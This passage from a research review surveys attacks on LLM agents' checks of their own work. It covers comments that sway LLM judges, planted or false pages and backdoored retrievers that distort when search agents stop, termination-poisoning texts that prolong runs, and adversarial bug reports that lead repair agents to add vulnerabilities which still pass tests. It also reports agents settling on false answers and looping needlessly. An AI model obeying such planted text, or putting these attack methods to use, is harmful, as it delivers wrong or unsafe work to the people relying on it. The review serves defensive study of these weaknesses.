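| Comment misdescribes the task | 67.1% | 66.7% | 50.7% |

The bare assertion misled judges more than the claim of expertise, which hardly changed these results. A false description of the task instead made judges reject correct programs. The largest drop in the study, 26.7 points, occurred when GPT-4o judged correct Java programs with such a description. An attacker can therefore use a comment to cause either false acceptance or false rejection.

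Without comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 65.2% of correct C++ programs and 20.7% of wrong ones, a factor *a*/*b* of 3.1. If only the wrong programs carry the assertion, it accepts 36.5% of them and the factor falls to 1.8. If six in ten attempts are correct, as in the earlier calculation, the share of delivered answers that are right would drop from 83% to 73%.

Moon and colleagues also had judges write test cases before giving a verdict, and the bias persisted. An agent that writes tests may still be biased in the same way, although unlike those judges it can also run them. The comment does not affect a test's result, but it might affect which tests the agent chooses and how it interprets the output.

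### Changes that look like no instruction

In the table, renaming variables lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on wrong programs almost as much as the outright assertion did. Moon and colleagues suggest that a judge may take unusual names for a sign of sophistication. A filter that looks for commands or claims would miss this change, since it contains neither.

Judges have also accepted answers with almost no content. In their survey, Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, submitted in place of an answer, passed in up to 80% to 90% of cases. The judges included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4. According to the survey, a judge tends to solve the problem itself instead of evaluating the submitted answer, and larger models do this more. A model checking its own answer has already solved the problem once, so it may be even more inclined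 to fill gaps from its own reasoning, though the study did not test this.

Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, found a related failure in judges that were given the true answer. The attacker submitted a reworded version of the question instead of an answer. GPT-3.5 accepted 61.8% of these submissions, GPT-4o 95.8% and o1 99.8%. The instructions are probably partly to blame, because they told the judge to accept input that "aligns with the question", as a reworded question arguably does. Liu and colleagues turned to this attack because modern models had been fairly resistant to direct commands in their early trials.

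### Judges from 2026

Most of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and several of the open models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also tested two larger models from 2025. Across seven attacks, the score GPT-5 gave rose in 82.8% of cases, but by only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale after adjusting for changes in the answer's quality. The open model gpt-oss-120B was more vulnerable, with scores rising in 92.1% of cases and by 2.6 points. If an agent uses a fixed pass mark, a shift as small as GPT-5's would matter mainly for answers just below the mark.

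Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on 300 pairs of answers. The worse answer in each pair carried a note claiming that somebody had verified it. The table shows how often the note reversed a verdict that was correct without it.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.3% |
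| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% |
| 14 decision models | 0% to 49.0% |

The decision models in the last row return probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text, so they are cheap to use as judges. Five of them resisted the note about as well as the large models did, and nine resisted it less well.

For the large models, the note often backfired. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the worse answer included the note, presumably because the model treated it as a reason for suspicion. Subramanian instructed every judge to ignore claims about grading and did not run the same test without that instruction, so the improvement over older judges may come from better models, the instruction or both. The notes were also fixed in advance, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the judges would perform against an attacker who can try again.

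Less conspicuous changes to an answer still swayed the same models. When the worse answer contained a made-up reference, about 30% of verdicts changed, in either direction, for every judge that writes text, including Opus with reasoning. That figure covers three kinds of reference, and an audit showed that most answers rewritten to add one kind, quotations, no longer had the same content. Tone had a larger effect, which held up under the audit. Most verdicts changed when the better answer sounded angry, fearful or sad, even though its substance was the same. Current models seem to have learned to discount text that addresses the grader, but not everything else that is irrelevant to whether an answer is right.

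### When a model judges its own answer

In all of these experiments, the model judged somebody else's work. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) studies a form of self-judgement in which the model answers a question and states how confident it is, for example 80%. An agent could use this figure to decide whether to stop.

The attacker could edit the user's question, the system prompt or the worked example that shows the model how to respond. Some attacks replaced words with synonyms or added typos while keeping the meaning close to the original. Others searched for a string of words that lowered the model's confidence across many questions, then added it to the system prompt. The questions came from medical exams and two collections that test general knowledge and reasoning. The main models were Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with further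 tests on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o.

The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. Although the search targeted only confidence, the attacks also changed answers, in the worst case every answer that had been correct. Confidence scores remained vulnerable when the model reasoned step by step or when several responses were averaged, and most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made things worse. Lower confidence would cause an agent with a confidence threshold to reject correct answers. An attacker who wants a wrong total delivered needs to raise confidence, which these attacks did not try to do.

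Applying the results for separate judges to an agent's self-check requires inference. The self-check has the same basic weakness, because it also mixes instructions with untrusted text. Two differences probably make it worse. First, the planted text in the experiments on judges affects only the verdict, but the accounts agent reads the supplier's file before it writes its script, so the same text can produce the wrong total and then help that total pass the check. Second, the agent starts out more lenient toward its own work, as the experiments on self-attribution bias found.

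Current judges' resistance to notes about verification may not carry over to agents either. Such a note looks out of place in an answer, since an honest author has little reason to address the grader. But a spreadsheet line saying that an accountant has checked the figures is normal, and an agent that treated it as a sign of an attack would reject many honest files. In this respect, the made-up references are a closer comparison than the notes, because they also look like ordinary content.

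The supplier has less control than the attacker in the experiments on judges, who writes or alters the answer itself. The supplier can influence the agent's check only through text that stays in the context or that the agent copies into its work. Some of the planted text may be lost if the software summarises the file before the check.

When planted text leads an agent to deliver more wrong answers, the text may have fooled the agent's check or only caused the agent to produce more wrong answers. None of these experiments separated the two effects on an agent. Researchers could do so by running the same agent on the same files with the planted text visible only during the work, only during the check, or during both, and counting the wrong answers that pass the check.

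### Defences in and around the judging prompt

The easiest defence is to change the prompt. An operator can mark off the untrusted text with delimiters such as quotation marks or tags, repeat the task after it, or add a warning. Others have tried filtering the text before the judge reads it. Li and colleagues compared eight defences on judges of machine translation.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Change from no defence, in points | Normal use preserved |
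|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | +1.4 | 93.4% |
| Task repeated after the answer | 63.8% | +4.1 | 92.2% |
| Extra instructions | 61.8% | +2.1 | 93.0% |
| Reserved markers for trusted instructions | 59.8% | −6.5 | 84.1% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | −32.0 | 43.3% |
| The same filter, applied passage by passage | 21.7% | −38.1 | 40.0% |
| Second LLM that looks for attacks | 27.3% | −32.4 | 66.7% |
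| Text split into unusual word fragments | 16.8% | −42.9 | 29.7% |

The last column shows the share of harmless answers that a filter let through or, for the other defences, how well the judge kept its normal scores. Delimiters, repetition and extra instructions left normal use almost intact but did not reduce the attacks. The defences that did reduce them also disrupted normal use. The second LLM offered the best balance, but it blocked a third of the harmless answers, which would be false rejections in an agent loop. Results varied widely between languages.

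The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than any of these additions. Under one attack, Mistral 7B failed to choose the good translation in 37.5% of cases with one published prompt and in 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues then optimised the prompt against this attack and reduced the failure rate to 14.2%. The rate was still 38.3% under a stronger attack that they had not used in the optimisation.

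Another approach, used by Liu and colleagues, is to judge the answer twice, the second time against a deliberately false "true answer". A correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If a submission passes both times, the verdict does not depend on the truth, and the system reports an attack. With o1 as judge, this caught nearly all of the reworded questions and still accepted 98.5% of the correct answers. With GPT-3.5 it missed many attacks. However, the method needs a known answer, and the accounts agent has none because the total is what it was asked to find.

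Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence they face, and other work suggests that such attackers do much better. JudgeDeceiver's search favours text that reads naturally, and the three detectors its developers tried missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. Even a search that aimed only at the judge got past many filters. Maloyan and Namiot report that their adaptive attack evaded a filter for improbable text in 58.4% of cases, a filter for typical commands in 63.7%, a trained classifier in 67.5% and all three together in 42.1%. Maloyan's thesis gives the same four numbers as rates of successful attack. Text that evades a filter may still fail to sway the judge, so if the numbers are evasion rates, as first reported, the filters stopped more attacks than the thesis implies.

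*Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against a series of increasingly robust targets and found that frontier models and the best available defences remain vulnerable to prompt injection that adapts to them. It did not examine judges in particular.

### Panels of judges

A panel gives the same answer to several judges and takes the majority verdict or the middle score. Panels were the most effective defence in Maloyan and Namiot's experiments. The adaptive attack succeeded against 26.8% of panels with five different models and 19.3% of panels with seven. Maloyan reports 39.4% for panels of three.

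Voting does not help automatically. Suppose that each of seven judges falls for the text with probability *q*, independently of the others. The attacker wins if at least four of them do, which happens with probability

sum over k = 4 to 7 of C(7, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of seven. The table applies this to three rates from the same experiments.

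| Chance that one judge is fooled (*q*) | Where the rate comes from | Chance that the majority is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Adaptive attack on Gemma 3 4B | 92% |
| 0.44 | Average for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 37% |
| 0.35 | Text from open models, reused on the two commercial ones | 20% |

A panel of seven judges as weak as Gemma 3 4B would do worse than one such judge. Maloyan makes the same point with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a larger majority is more reliable only if each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently. Even seven judges as robust as GPT-4 would be fooled more often than the panels in the experiment were. The reported 19.3% is closest to the last row, where the attacker prepared the text on one model and then used it on the others. The match may be partly coincidental, since the real panels mixed strong and weak models. But it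 suggests that much of a panel's strength comes from the attacker having optimised against only one judge, and an attacker who could test text against the whole panel would probably do better.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Maloyan found in preliminary experiments that panels of related models helped much less, because their members made the same mistakes. Asking the agent's own model seven times would be an extreme case of this. Different models can also share a weakness. In Subramanian's tests, made-up references changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes text. A panel of these models would help less if the references changed the same verdicts for each judge, but whether they did is not known. A panel also gives little protection against a false entry in the supplier's file if every judge relies on that file.

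## Retrieved content that makes an agent stop too early or too late

After each search, a search agent reads the results and decides whether it can answer or should search again. An attacker who manipulates this sufficiency check can succeed earlier than one who targets the judges in the previous section, which evaluated finished answers. The attacker can make the agent stop before it reaches the right evidence or keep searching after it has found it.

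Suppose the accounts department asks its agent which discount applies to an invoice. The agent searches the company's files and the supplier's website, finds a page about discounts and must decide whether that page settles the question. An attacker may control what it sees. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that it looks up. The survey distinguishes attacks on the collection of documents available to the agent, on the retriever (the program that ranks those documents and chooses which ones the agent sees) and on the model that writes the answer.

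### Stopping errors without an attacker

Search agents often misjudge when to stop even if nobody interferes. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, in which agents trained to search answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *DoGBench* also cites evidence that models may follow superficial rules, such as stopping after a certain number of turns, instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

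*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) measures the opposite error in Search-R1, another trained search agent. Each time the agent chose to search again, the researchers tested whether it could already answer correctly from what it had. It could in 143 of 523 cases (27.3%), spread over 70 of the 200 questions. For 60 of these questions, the final answer was still right, so the extra searches only wasted effort. For the other ten, the agent could have answered correctly earlier but ended with a wrong answer. The earlier calculation predicted this loss of accuracy for false rejections.

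Always stopping the search at the right time would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, but that requires knowing the answer in advance. Uniform limits worked less well. Accuracy was 34.0% with one search per question and 47.0% with four, about the same as when the agent decided for itself when to stop.

### A true answer to a neighbouring question

The supplier's website might state last year's discount correctly, but if the agent applies it to this year's invoice, the answer is wrong. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term lazy grounding for when an agent takes true evidence for a closely related question as the answer to its own. For example, an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture names the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. A filter for false or disreputable pages would not help, since nothing on the page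 is false.

To test this, the researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them so that the wording stayed similar but the correct answer changed. They then mixed documents that truthfully answered the rewritten questions into real Google results. To avoid contaminating the public web, they did this without publishing the documents. Three models each attempted every original question three times with the added documents and three times without.

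Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but the drop varied widely between models. Tongyi DeepResearch lost 8.9 points on average and GPT-5 mini 8.5, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 0.3. The largest drop was Tongyi's on xbench, from 69.3% to 52.0%. Every model sometimes gave the neighbouring answer, in 5% to 36% of runs depending on the benchmark.

Gemini's average is so low partly because its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In at least one case on that benchmark, it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one. In a sample of 100 xbench runs per model, the search results always included excerpts from the added documents, but Gemini opened at least one of these documents in only two runs, compared with 74 for Tongyi. Gemini's resistance may therefore come as much from how it chooses pages as from how it judges them.

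The study measured answers, not search length, so it does not directly show that the added documents made agents stop sooner. In one case, the agent kept searching. Tongyi was asked for a chemical compound's catalogue number and identified the value in the added document as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong substance's catalogue number.

Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer in 15% of runs when the document appeared late in the search and in 9% when it appeared early. The agent may be more likely to stop after a long search, but with 100 runs for each position, the difference could be due to chance.

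Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supports. With GPT-5 mini, the agent then adopted the neighbouring answer in 14.3% of cases, down from 20.7%. But accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so when the agent avoided this error, it usually made a different one.

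### One false page that ends the search

A false page can have a much larger effect when it states an answer outright and the agent would have to piece the correct one together from several documents. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 such tasks. One asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate records and delivery records. A separate set of accounts and gate records leads to the same answer. The attacked version keeps all these documents and adds a short trade review that names a different supplier.

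| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | False answer given on tasks solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four stronger models lost 66 to 88 points. The first column shows that they could do the tasks, so the false page must have changed how they searched or what they accepted. Runs that ended in the false answer had shorter searches and covered fewer of the records. In some runs, the agent gave the page's answer even though it had already retrieved records that refuted the page. Instructions to verify claims reduced the damage but did not remove it. In a different research framework, GPT-5.4 lost 48 points.

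A small model in *DRNOISE* explains how a capable agent can fail by stopping. Suppose that refuting the false page takes *m* pieces of evidence. Before each search the agent stops with probability *s*, and each search finds the next piece with probability *p*. A fruitless search changes nothing, so the outcome depends on whether the agent finds the next piece before it stops. With no limit on searches, the probability of this is

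(1 − s) × p / (s + (1 − s) × p)

and the probability of finding all the pieces is this value raised to the power *m*. Take *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, which are invented numbers. The agent finds one necessary piece in 82% of cases, three in 55% and five in 37%. In the worst case, it gives the false answer whenever it stops too soon. A larger budget cannot rescue an agent that stops by choice. And if only the false page tempts it to stop, the same agent can have a perfect record on questions without such a page.

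A page's position in the search results also matters. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles in total, so that models could not answer from memory. They put one false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search and left the true articles available. Six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 answered 587 questions ten times each. The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agents could use their tools for up to 100 rounds, but they rarely searched further when sources conflicted and remained confident in wrong answers. Even long searches did not reliably help, because the agents often failed to combine what they had found.

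A seller can use the same weakness without publishing anything false. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in stores that steer them towards inferior products. Failed runs often ended after the agent had compared only a few visible options and found one that met the basic requirements. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else in the catalogue. They call the resulting failure premature search closure. Stopping at the first few acceptable options makes sense if they are a fair sample, but here the store chooses them. Agents often declared that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so the declaration is weak evidence of a thorough search.

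### Planted documents that redirect the search

An agent that searches repeatedly can recover from a misleading page. In one example from *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find out whether two plants are both orchids. It reads an attacker's document that promotes a different answer, notes that the information conflicts and returns to the original question. Older attacks often failed this way because each planted document tried to produce the attacker's answer directly.

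KidnapRAG uses a series of documents that the agent finds one after another. The first looks relevant to the question but gives the agent a reason to search for something else. The next ones keep it on that new search, and the last supplies the attacker's answer. By then, the attacker has written much of the recent evidence in the agent's context. The agent has also replaced its original question with a new one, so its sufficiency check probably tests whether the new search is complete.

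Choi and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the agent's response.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| QwQ 32B | 51% | 57% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 23% | 53% | 39% |

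The share of responses with the correct answer also fell, from about 70% to between 20% and 46% on HotpotQA. The attacker's answer was a fixed harmful phrase unrelated to the question. Any check that compared the response with the original question should have caught it, so these agents failed to check their answers properly as well as to search properly.

Much of the attack's effect comes from spreading the content across a sequence of documents. When the researchers merged the same content into a single document, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% for Qwen and from 51% to 6% for QwQ. Longer sequences helped up to a point, but QwQ was most vulnerable with three intermediate documents, and adding a fourth cut the success rate to 31%. The table gives each model's result at the sequence length that worked best against it, so an attacker who had to choose the length in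 advance would do somewhat worse.

The experiments also favour the attacker in other ways. The researchers first asked the agent the question and watched which searches it made, then planted five documents for each search. Many commercial research agents display their searches, but a supplier may not know what the accounts department will ask. When the researchers retested two models without first watching their searches, the models gave the attacker's answer in 23% to 38% of cases. On the open web, the planted documents would also have to compete with established pages, and a search engine might never index them.

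Simple defences gave uneven protection: repeating the task after the retrieved text, marking that text as untrusted, and filtering out suspicious documents. On HotpotQA, they cut the attack's success rate against QwQ from 51% to between 10% and 18%. Against Llama, marking the text cut the rate from 64% to 22%, but repeating the task resulted in a rate of 66%.

### A compromised retriever

A company can keep out planted documents by letting its agent search only a collection that the company controls. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows that this is not enough if the retriever comes from somebody else. Companies often download retrievers from public repositories because training one is expensive. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained retrievers that work normally until the user's question contains a certain trigger, and left the documents and the agent unchanged.

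In the main tests, the answers' F1 score (overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100) changed by less than two points on questions without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. The trigger can be a common word, such as "author". F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points on 90 questions that happened to contain it.

One version of the attack hides useful evidence and returns irrelevant passages instead, which lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Another returns the same document whatever the agent searches for. The researchers chose an existing article on the cathedral of Pavia. It was among the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of questions, and F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. This shows that an attacker can control what the agent reads, but the researchers did not test whether the agent would adopt an answer stated in such a document. To get a chosen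 answer without adding documents, an attacker would need the collection to already include a document containing that answer, such as an outdated price list.

When every set of results included the cathedral article, agents made about one more search per question than usual. They apparently detected that something was missing, but every further search went through the same retriever.

A third version is designed to prolong the search by favouring passages after which agents tend to keep looking. At its strongest setting, agents made 78% to 88% more searches, their contexts grew by 81% to 87%, and they took 80% to 126% longer. Their answers also got worse, with F1 falling by 24 to 29 points.

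Further training on clean data did not repair the retrievers, and F1 was still 23 to 30 points lower with the trigger than without it. A company that downloads a compromised retriever cannot count on removing the fault by adapting the retriever to its own documents.

### From malfunction to termination poisoning

An agent with a compromised retriever has some reason to keep searching, because it lacks the evidence it needs. An attacker can also prolong a run when the agent already has its answer. An early version of this attack told the agent to repeat itself. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) added such a command to the user's request in 144 simulated tasks. The failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents based on GPT-3.5, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2.

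The command had much less effect when it reached the agent through outside content. The researchers built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheets. When the command was in the user's request, it succeeded in 90% of cases with the email agent and 85% with the spreadsheet agent. It succeeded in only 20% of cases when it was in a received email, and never when it was in a spreadsheet, even if the file contained nothing else. The researchers suspect that an agent working with numbers largely ignores text in the file. These results are only mildly reassuring, because the agents used early models and the command was crude and unrelated to the task.

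Termination poisoning is less conspicuous. The planted text leads the agent to believe that its task is unfinished, so the agent continues with steps that look like careful work. Xu and colleagues, whose *LoopTrap* study from May 2026 introduced the term, measure the effect as step amplification:

step amplification = steps under attack / steps in a normal run

An agent that normally takes six steps and takes 24 under attack has a step amplification of 4.

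The study tested eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. It used ten kinds of misleading text, each adapted to every task, and ran each combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. Some texts misstate how much of the work is complete. Others exploit tendencies that models share with people, such as deference to authority or reluctance to waste earlier effort. A third group changes what the task seems to require so that the requirements never end, and the rest reward the agent for continuing.

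These fixed texts produced an average step amplification of 2.33. Praise for the agent's progress was the most effective on average, at 2.71, followed by false claims of authority at 2.56. A few texts had no effect or reduced the number of steps. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking finished slightly sooner than normal when the text made its subtasks depend on each other in a circle.

Xu and colleagues then built an automated attacker, also called LoopTrap. It estimates which kinds of text the agent is likely to follow, then writes a text for the task and revises it if it fails. Its step amplification averaged 3.57 and reached a maximum of 25.

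| Model | Fixed texts, average | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.57 |

Resistance to the fixed texts did not predict resistance to the adaptive system. Gemini 3 Pro was among the models least affected by the fixed texts but the most affected by the adaptive ones. A company that tested its agent only with a standard list of misleading texts could misjudge how well it resists adaptive ones.

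Much of the advantage came from fitting the text to the task. In one case study, GPT-4o had to find which two members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, have the capitals that are farthest apart. It ignored a general text about thoroughness and finished in seven steps. A text that mentioned capitals and distances looked like part of the assignment, and the agent then took 24 steps, mostly searching six websites for a table of distances.

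### Which tasks resisted

The agent resisted manipulation better on tasks whose completion it could verify objectively. False claims of authority gave a step amplification of 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. History questions were the most vulnerable overall. A suggestion that the research is incomplete is harder to dismiss for a historical event, where the agent can always consult another source, than for a calculation, which has a definite end. Similarly, planted text misled LLM judges less on mathematics than on summaries.

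Xu and colleagues list scientific research among the open-ended tasks where agents are more susceptible to praise, but praise had one of its weakest effects on science questions, at 1.68. They suggest that facts about the physical world limit how much the text can influence the agent.

The accounts department's question about the total owed should be fairly resistant, because a sum is complete once it includes every row. A request to review the supplier's invoices for anything unusual would be more exposed, because the agent has no definite way to tell when the review is finished, and a note in the file about further checks would seem relevant.

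### What step amplification leaves out

Xu and colleagues measured how many steps the agents took, not how accurate their answers were. They used simulated tools, with program-generated results suited to each task, because real websites change or fail, which would have made normal and attacked runs harder to compare. This is reasonable for counting steps, but little can be learned from the answers. In the ASEAN case, both runs ended with Indonesia and the Philippines, which is wrong because Hanoi and Naypyidaw are both farther from Jakarta than Manila is. The study therefore cannot show whether prolonged runs make answers worse, leave them unchanged or occasionally improve them through extra checking.

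The paper is also inconsistent about which model is most vulnerable. One passage lists GPT-4o as the most vulnerable, with a step amplification of 3.06, and Gemini 3 Pro as the most resistant, at 1.72. In the detailed results, GPT-4o-mini has the highest average (3.50) and GLM-5 the lowest (1.31), and a later passage matches these results. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall average, but it makes the ranking of individual models somewhat uncertain.

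The adaptive system's reported success rate is 86.3%, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed text on each model, where success means at least doubling the number of steps the agent takes. However, the system had up to 20 rounds of three attempts on each task, and it needed only one success. After a failed attempt, it read a record of what the agent had done. A supplier cannot watch the run, so it would have to rehearse on a similar agent, and the text might then work less well on the company's own agent.

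### Longer runs that still give the right answer

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates the tools an agent calls so that the task still succeeds but takes many more calls. A user who looks only at the answer has no reason to suspect anything. The paper contrasts this approach with the 2024 malfunction attack, which often prevented the agent from finishing.

*OverServe* (2026) describes two runs in which the wording of the request and the behaviour of a tool together led the agent to make 42 tool calls instead of the usual five. In each run, 38 of the calls only checked the status of a process. All four checks of the finished task passed. This is an unusual form of false rejection because the agent was right that the service had not reported completion, and its mistake was to trust the service.

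*Clawdrain* (2026) observes that evaluations rarely separate an agent's resource use from whether it completes the task and answers correctly. The compromised retriever is one of the few cases with figures for both resource use and correctness, but the agent had worse evidence as well as a longer search, so its loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to the late stop alone. To isolate the effect of stopping late, researchers would have to use real tools, prolong runs in which the agent already has good evidence, and compare its final answer with the one it would have given earlier.

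Both *OverServe* runs continued until their 40-turn limit. A fixed limit on turns or spending caps the cost of such an attack, but *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that the limits in deployed agents may be missing, switched off or applied to only part of the loop.

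## Requests that lead to harmful code which passes its tests

An attacker who can influence the request can cause harm without misleading the agent's search or its judgement of the result. The agent can do what the request describes, check its work correctly and still deliver harmful code. Researchers have studied this mainly in program repair, where an agent receives a bug report and returns a patch (a set of changes to the code). Many software projects take bug reports from anyone and rely heavily on tests to decide whether to accept a patch.

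### From bug report to patch

Suppose the accounts department's invoice software is open source, and a supplier reports that it crashes on credit notes. The agent reads the report, finds the code responsible and writes a short program that reproduces the crash. It changes the code, then runs that program again, usually with some of the project's existing tests. When everything passes, it stops and submits the patch. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) describes checks that may come before and after these steps. A filter may screen the report before the agent sees it. After the agent submits the patch, the project's servers run the full set of tests, and a program or a person may review the patch before it becomes part of the software.

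The agent uses the report to decide what code to change and to check the result, because the report is its main source for how the fixed software should behave. Suppose the supplier describes the crash correctly but also asks for an addition that would let outsiders run commands on the company's computers. The agent has to make both changes to do everything in the report, so if it leaves out the addition, it may conclude that its work is unfinished.

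Tests do not correct this, because they check only the behaviour that somebody expected. A test that imports a credit note passes if the import works, whatever else the patch contains. Nobody has to falsify the result, and the agent's own tests can be sound. Even an oracle test passes, because the patch does fix the crash. The harmful code may also stay inactive until it receives a particular input, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

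An experiment in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that watching the agent work would not reveal the problem either. The researchers gave the agent a report with a harmful suggestion, but replaced all its intermediate outputs with ones recorded during a clean run. With Kimi K2, the attack still succeeded in 47.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% when the agent worked freely. They attribute this to contamination of the model's stored representations of earlier text. Put more simply, the report was still in the context when the model wrote the patch.

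### Three measures of success

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark SWEADV from 150 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They produced five reports for each bug. Each report keeps the original problem and adds a request that leads to one of five weaknesses, such as running an outsider's commands or protecting sensitive data with an outdated method. They gave all 750 reports to mini-SWE-agent, a simple repair agent, with three models. They counted a patch as vulnerable only if the repaired code used the harmful part.

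For *N* attempts, let *F* be the number of patches that pass the tests, *I* the number that contain the intended weakness, and *S* the number that do both. The benchmark's measures are

fix rate = F / N

injection success rate = I / N

attack success rate = S / N

Only the attack success rate measures false acceptance, where a patch contains the weakness and still passes the tests. A high fix rate may mean that the agent repaired the bug and ignored the harmful request. A high injection success rate may include many patches that the tests rejected because they broke something else.

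| Model | Fix rate, original reports | Fix rate, adversarial reports | Injection success rate | Attack success rate | Passing patches with the weakness (S / F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

The attack had little effect on the repairs, so a maintainer would not notice a drop in quality. GPT-5-Mini even repaired more bugs than before, perhaps because the adversarial reports contained more detailed instructions.

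Patches with the weakness passed the tests about as often as patches without it. With GPT-5-Mini, 64% of the patches with the weakness passed, compared with 60% of those without it. The figures were 72% and 76% for MiniMax-M2.5, and 64% and 66% for DeepSeek-R. If a patch without the weakness counts as a right answer and a patch with it as a wrong one, the factor *a*/*b* from the first section is between 0.94 and 1.06. A factor this close to 1 means that the tests were nearly useless for security, although they still caught failed repairs.

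The reports had an advantage because Trad and colleagues kept each one only after it had produced the weakness in a trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and revised those that failed. The results therefore apply to an attacker who first tests reports on a similar agent. They also show that reports tested on one model can work on others, since nobody adapted them to the three models in the table.

In a follow-up, 85.4% of the 206 reports that had succeeded against all three models also led a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to add the weakness. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. This experiment cannot show that, because the 206 reports were selected for having succeeded against the other models, so their success rate against those models is necessarily 100%.

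### Other attacks on repair agents

SWExploit, an earlier attack, rewrites bug reports and then revises them in response to the agent's patches. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* on reports from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs, with up to ten rounds of revision. They used 12 combinations of three agents and five Claude and Gemini models.

Their highest success rate, 91%, is the share of correct patches that were vulnerable. It comes from mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which repaired only 11% of the bugs, so about 10% of all attempts produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests. SWE-agent, a fuller version of the same agent, had a rate of 87% with Claude Sonnet 4 but repaired 45% of the bugs, so the attack succeeded in 39% of attempts. The better repair agent was more dangerous here, mainly because more of its patches would be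 accepted.

Chen, He and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable if a static analyser, which examines code without running it, flagged code that the rest of the program used. They then tried to trigger the weakness with prepared inputs and succeeded for 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination. Other inputs might have triggered weaknesses in more patches.

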